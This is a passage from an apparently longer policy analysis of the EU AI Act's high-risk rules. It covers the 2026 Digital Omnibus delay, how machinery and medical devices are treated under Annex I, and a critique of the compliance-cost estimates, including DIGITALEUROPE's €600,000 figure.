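Annex III of the Act lists uses that count as high-risk, including hiring, exam scoring and credit scoring. AI is also high-risk if it is a product covered by the existing EU product laws in Annex I, or a safety component of such a product, and the product needs an assessment by an outside body.

The same core duties apply to both kinds of high-risk system. *European AI Standards* (Kilian, Jäck and Ebel, 2025) lists them as risk management, data quality, documentation, record-keeping, information for users, human oversight, and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

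Section A of the AI Act's Annex I includes toys, radio equipment and medical devices, whose makers must meet the requirements of both the Act and the product law. Section B includes cars, aircraft and marine equipment. Most of the Act doesn't apply directly to these products, and the Commission is supposed to work the Act's requirements into each sector's own law over time.

Clinical triage can fall under both annexes. Annex III names emergency triage, and triage software can also be a medical device. In that case the provider follows the assessment procedure for medical devices.

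Supervision is split too. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 and put the AI Office in sole charge of systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. The exceptions include regulated products, critical infrastructure and financial institutions. So the AI Office supervises a developer's own office assistant, a financial regulator supervises a bank's credit scorer, and a national product-safety authority supervises a triage device, even if all three run on the same model.

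The Commission estimated that member states would need at least 117 staff to supervise the systems now assigned to the AI Office, compared with 55 in a single office. Using a single office would save about €3.7 million a year, which is small next to what firms would spend on compliance.

### Why the high-risk rules were postponed

The Act states its high-risk duties in general terms and leaves the detail to technical standards. A firm that follows an approved standard gets a "presumption of conformity". The European Commission explains that this means authorities have to prove the product breaks the law. Without standards, a firm must work out for itself how much testing is enough.

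The Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for these documents in May 2023. In March 2025 Kilian and colleagues reported that the votes on cybersecurity and quality management were forecast for July 2026 and the vote on record-keeping for late September. The duties for Annex III uses were due to start on 2 August 2026. Firms with experience of similar rules said they often needed more than 12 months to prepare.

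Some of the delay came from the technology. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026) points to the partly random behavior of AI systems, their dependence on data, and immature evaluation methods. The process also caused delay, and Smith's *Navigating the AI Act standards maze* describes it as troubled by disputes over working methods and participation.

Breadth also made the work harder. The standard on human oversight has to suit both a factory, where a worker must be able to step in without stopping production, and a trading system that acts faster than anyone can react. A standard that fits both will probably be vague, and the triangles in the three-use example don't include this drawback of uniformity.

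The Omnibus postponed the duties for Annex III uses by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, and those for Annex I products by a year, to 2 August 2028. In *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), the European Parliament's research service also blames the delay on member states that were late in naming their authorities.

The Commission tried to estimate what the delay would save. It put the cost of the high-risk rules at €100 million to €500 million a year for all providers together, plus about €100 million for checking compliance. Without standards, it expected these costs to be 34% higher, an extra €68 million to €204 million a year.

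The 34% comes from a survey with 44 responses from companies that had pledged to comply early. A fifth expected costs to rise by at least 80%, 13% expected a rise of 50% to 80%, and 27% expected a rise of 20% to 50%. The other 40% gave no figure. Assigning the three groups increases of 80%, 65% and 35% gives an average of 34% only if the companies that gave no figure are counted as expecting no increase. Among the companies that gave a figure, the average is about 57%.

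Suppose the rules would prevent harm worth B a year and cost C a year with standards in place, or 1.34C without them. Starting without standards is worth B − 1.34C a year, while waiting is worth nothing. If the rules are worth having at all, B is greater than C, so waiting is better only if B exceeds C by less than 34%, or 57% on the other average. This assumes that the costs recur every year. The case for waiting is stronger if firms would have to build a system now and rebuild it once the standards arrive, and stronger still if there are too few approved assessors.

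The Commission counted the savings from delaying the rules but put no monetary value on the harm they would have prevented in the meantime. The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital and AI Omnibus* calls the savings estimates for the wider package of digital reforms "overly simplistic and one-sided", which seems fair on this point.

### Machinery moved and medical devices stayed

Industry's main demand was to move every Section A product to Section B, but the legislators moved only machinery. Medical devices stayed in Section A, although the Commission had proposed in December 2025 to move them. Comparing the two industries will therefore show how the two designs differ in practice.

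| | Machinery (Section B) | Medical devices (Section A) |
|---|---|---|
| Where the AI duties will be | In the Machinery Regulation | In the AI Act, alongside the medical-device rules |
| What the Commission must still write | AI requirements for machines, to apply by 2 August 2028 | Limits on duplicated duties, by 2 August 2027 |
| What happens if it is late | Machines have no specific high-risk AI requirements | Makers have to meet the duplicated duties |
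| Who assesses the AI, if anyone outside the firm does | Bodies approved under machinery law | Medical-device bodies that also meet AI Act criteria |

For machinery, the Omnibus keeps the requirements, but the Commission must add them to the Machinery Regulation by a delegated act, the same kind of secondary legislation it can use to change the compute threshold. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) gives examples of the AI involved, such as anti-collision devices and cameras that detect people near a machine. A manufacturer shouldn't have to put such a component through one assessment under the AI Act and the whole machine through another. EUROGIP points out that how well this works will depend on what the Commission writes.

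For products still in Section A, the Commission must now identify which AI Act duties can be limited because the product law already gives equal or better protection. It must do this by delegated act, without lowering the overall level of protection. A maker that already keeps a thorough risk file for a medical device might then not need a separate one for its AI.

The Omnibus uses a simpler method for cybersecurity. If a product meets the security requirements of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, and the maker's formal declaration of conformity covers them, it counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements too. This removes duplicated work without moving any product from one regime to the other, but it works only where two laws impose the same requirements.

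The two designs may differ most when the Commission misses a deadline, which is a realistic worry since the standards were late. The AI in a machine would still have to meet general machinery safety law, but no specific rules on data quality or human oversight. A device maker would pay for some duplicated work, but patients would keep the protection. The case for the Section A design is stronger where a mistake would harm many people before anyone noticed, which probably applies more to diagnostic software than to a robot arm.

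### Whether the rules really overlap

DIGITALEUROPE's *Q&A* (2026) argues for moving every product. DIGITALEUROPE is a trade association for technology and industrial firms, and the document lists its opponents' objections in order to answer them, so it isn't the best source for judging them. But it shows clearly where the two sides disagree.

TÜV AI.Lab, part of the certification industry, found that 11 of the 12 laws then in Section A had no AI-specific requirements. Certification bodies warned that moving those products would leave a gap of five to ten years while the EU updated the laws. A group of 32 organisations, including consumer groups, doctors and hospitals, made a similar argument about patients and consumers. The German trade union federation worried about people who work next to AI-controlled machines.

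DIGITALEUROPE replies that the requirements would stay the same and only the legal route would change, and that adopting delegated acts is much faster than amending twelve laws. It adds that certification bodies earn fees from compulsory outside assessments. That is true, but DIGITALEUROPE's members have at least as much money at stake in avoiding those assessments.

TÜV AI.Lab's finding supports the fear of a gap, but it also implies that duplication is limited. If the law on toys contains nothing about biased training data, an AI Act duty to check for bias can't duplicate it. The overlap must be in general work that both laws require, such as risk files, quality systems and documentation.

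DIGITALEUROPE also argues that nobody complains about AI in cars and aircraft, which have always been in Section B. This is weak evidence because the rules don't exist yet. Under the Omnibus, those sectors' laws are expected to take in the AI requirements only "in due course". The wording is also looser for aircraft than for machines. The Commission must take the AI Act's requirements "into account" when it writes new rules for aircraft, but it must make sure that new rules for machines reflect them.

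Under Article 43(3), the manufacturer follows the product law's procedure, and the assessor checks the AI requirements as part of it. One answer in the *Q&A* describes this correctly, but another states that manufacturers must run two separate assessments on the same product. DIGITALEUROPE's point about capacity is stronger. Only about 20 of the 44 bodies that assess medical devices planned to seek approval under the AI Act. If all 44 were the same size, each of those 20 would have to handle 2.2 times as many AI devices as it would with all 44 approved.

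A single set of paperwork can't resolve some conflicts between rules. According to DIGITALEUROPE, the AI Act requires makers to reduce risks as far as is technically feasible, while the medical-device rules accept a risk that the clinical benefit justifies. A triage tool could miss fewer heart attacks by marking more patients as urgent, but other patients would then wait longer. Someone has to decide which rule governs that choice. Companies seem to find such problems harder than the Act itself. *Simplifying European AI Regulation* (2025), an interview study, found that companies struggled most with overlapping EU laws, particularly where the AI Act meets the rules on medical devices, machinery and finance.

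### Where the €600,000 comes from

When the legislators agreed to move machinery, DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus* (2026) said the change would save a typical small or medium-sized firm up to €600,000 in duplicated first-year costs. This is the most prominent estimate of what the overlap costs, but it is weak.

Two months earlier, DIGITALEUROPE's *Omnibus joint industry letter* (2026) had used the same figure for the whole initial cost of a high-risk system. According to a footnote, the figure combines the €319,000 at the top of the Commission's range with about €100,000 a year for compliance staff, more than €200,000 for certification, and 10% to 20% of managers' time. Without the managers' time, the total is already about €619,000.

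| Source | What the figure covers | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Study for the Commission | All first-year costs of a 50-person firm with one product | €216,000–€319,000 |
| CEPS | A new quality management system | €193,000–€330,000, then €71,400 a year |
| Kilian and colleagues | One small start-up's compliance staff | About €100,000 a year |
| Kilian and colleagues | One medical technology company's certification | More than €200,000 |
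| Kilian and colleagues | Legal technology companies' total costs | €200,000–€300,000 a year |
| DIGITALEUROPE | "Duplicative" first-year costs | Up to €600,000 |

Kilian and colleagues interviewed 23 organisations, and the staff and certification figures are forecasts from different companies, so their sum may not match the costs of any real firm. The Commission's range was also meant to cover total costs, so adding certification to it may count some of the work twice. Kilian sits on the board of the German AI Association and runs an AI testing company, so he has reasons to stress both the burden of the rules and the need for testing.

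The larger problem is the word "duplicative", because most of the AI requirements will return through the Machinery Regulation in 2028, and makers will have to pay to meet them there. Moving machinery to that law can save only the cost of meeting the same requirements twice.

The duplicated cost depends mostly on quality systems, the documented procedures a firm uses to control its design and testing. CEPS, a Brussels think tank whose estimates fed into the Commission's figures, stresses that only a firm without a quality system pays the full cost of setting one up (CEPS 2021). The medical-device rules already require one. Suppose a device maker expects an AI Act bill of €300,000, including €200,000 for a quality system. Its existing system already does three-quarters of that job. If the assessor accepts the existing system, the bill is €150,000. If the assessor insists on a separate one,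 the bill is €300,000, and the extra €150,000 is the duplicated cost.

The Act already allows firms to build the AI requirements into their existing systems, and the Commission must publish guidelines on this by 1 August 2027. So the duplicated cost will depend more on how assessors behave than on the law's structure, and nobody knows yet how they will behave.

DIGITALEUROPE also puts the cost of running two regimes at €31 billion over five years for 2.2 million manufacturers. That is €6.2 billion a year, about ten times the top of the Commission's range for all high-risk providers in the EU. The Commission's estimate of savings from the Omnibus, €297 million to €433 million, has no entry for overlap with product laws. Between half and three-quarters of those savings come from relaxing a duty to train staff about AI.

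### Put the costs into the comparison

In the three-use example, adding a separate rate for triage to a single rate for everything else was worth $378 a day. That ignored what it costs to run a separate rule. A sector rule pays for itself if

G > A + n × (F + D)

where G is its yearly gain, A is what regulators spend on it, n is the number of firms it covers, F is what each firm spends on work that the rule really needs, and D is what each firm spends repeating work for another regulator.

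Suppose the real market is 100 times the size of the example, so G is $13.8 million a year. Regulators spend $3 million a year, and each firm spends $200,000 on necessary work.

| Case | Gain | Regulators' cost | Firms' necessary cost | Duplicated cost | Net gain a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 firms, no duplication | $13.8m | $3m | $8m | $0 | $2.8m |
| 40 firms, $100,000 duplicated by each | $13.8m | $3m | $8m | $4m | −$1.2m |
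| 20 firms, $100,000 duplicated by each | $13.8m | $3m | $4m | $2m | $4.8m |
| 40 firms, same duplication, market twice as large | $27.6m | $3m | $8m | $4m | $12.6m |

Duplication makes an otherwise worthwhile rule wasteful in the second row. The third row has the same use of AI, but it is spread across fewer firms, so fewer firms pay the fixed costs. Sector rules are therefore cheapest where a few large suppliers serve the whole sector and hardest to justify where many small ones do. The gain in the table is from an ideal charge, so a duty that also made each use safer would be worth more.

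The same figures help in deciding whether to merge two regimes. In the last row, a merger that removed all the duplication would save $4 million a year. If it left triage without any special rule for one year while officials rewrote the law, society would lose the $12.6 million that the overlapping rules would have provided, and the merger would take just over three years to make up the loss. If the gap lasted five years, the shortest the certification bodies warned of, it would take almost 16. The Omnibus sets the same date for the new machinery requirements as for the AI Act's own product rules, which on paper leaves no extra gap.

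### Small firms

Fixed costs burden small firms most. DIGITALEUROPE claims in its letter that costs of €600,000 would take 30% to 40% of a smaller firm's profits, which implies profits of €1.5 million to €2 million. If the duplicated part were €150,000, as in the device maker's case, it would take 7.5% to 10% of those profits.

Even that could keep some firms out of the market. Suppose a developer of triage software earns €2 per thousand queries before compliance costs. If compliance costs a fixed €200,000 a year, the developer needs 100 million queries a year to break even. Another €100,000 of duplicated work raises that to 150 million. Developers that would handle between 100 million and 150 million queries leave or never start, and some of their customers may turn to a general chatbot that no medical regulator has checked, as in the earlier example of the diagnostic tool.

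The Omnibus lets smaller firms use a simplified form for technical documentation, and the smallest can also meet some quality-system duties in a simpler way. The savings on documentation may be small, since the Commission expected them to be about €2,000 per high-risk system for newly eligible mid-sized firms.

Company size is also the wrong basis for some of this relief, since a company with 20 employees can sell triage software to hundreds of hospitals. As with general-purpose models, reach would be a better basis, and most medical software companies presumably know roughly how many patients their products assess.

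### What nobody can measure yet

The companies that Kilian and colleagues interviewed were predicting what they would spend on duties that hadn't started, under unfinished standards. Their estimates might be too high, if firms learn to comply more efficiently and competition lowers consultants' fees, or too low, if assessors turn out to be scarce. DIGITALEUROPE points out that when the EU tightened its medical-device rules, certification times went from 9–12 months to 12–24 months and costs rose by 260%. That is a good reason to expect trouble when the AI rules start. But the medical-device rules were sector rules, so the example doesn't show that moving AI duties into sector law would make them cheap.

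The benefits are even less certain. None of the cost estimates includes an estimate of how many wrong diagnoses or factory accidents the rules would prevent, so we can't tell from them whether the rules are worth having.

After August 2028, the different treatment of machinery and medical devices will make some of this measurable. Medical devices already take longer to certify, so it would be better to compare AI products with other products in the same industry than to compare the two industries directly. Suppose certification times rise from 15 months to 21 for AI medical devices and from 15 to 17 for other devices. The AI rules then account for about four extra months. If the same calculation for machinery gives one month, the two-regime design adds roughly three months more. Somebody would have to start collecting the figures now, because nobody can measure later how long certification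 took before the rules began.

The transition will distort the early results. If a maker sells one unit of a high-risk product before the deadline, it can go on selling the same design without meeting the new duties until it changes the design significantly. Makers therefore have a reason to launch products early in 2028 and then avoid significant changes, even ones that would make the products safer. This is another notch, and it discourages the improvements that a safety regulator should want most. The first products to go through the full process will be new designs and heavily changed ones, which are likely to cost more than average to assess.

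The costs will also be known long before the benefits. Firms will know within months what they paid, but injuries are rare enough that a real difference between the two industries could take years to show. A government that reviews the rules in 2030 may have good evidence on compliance costs but hardly any on whether the rules prevented injuries to patients.
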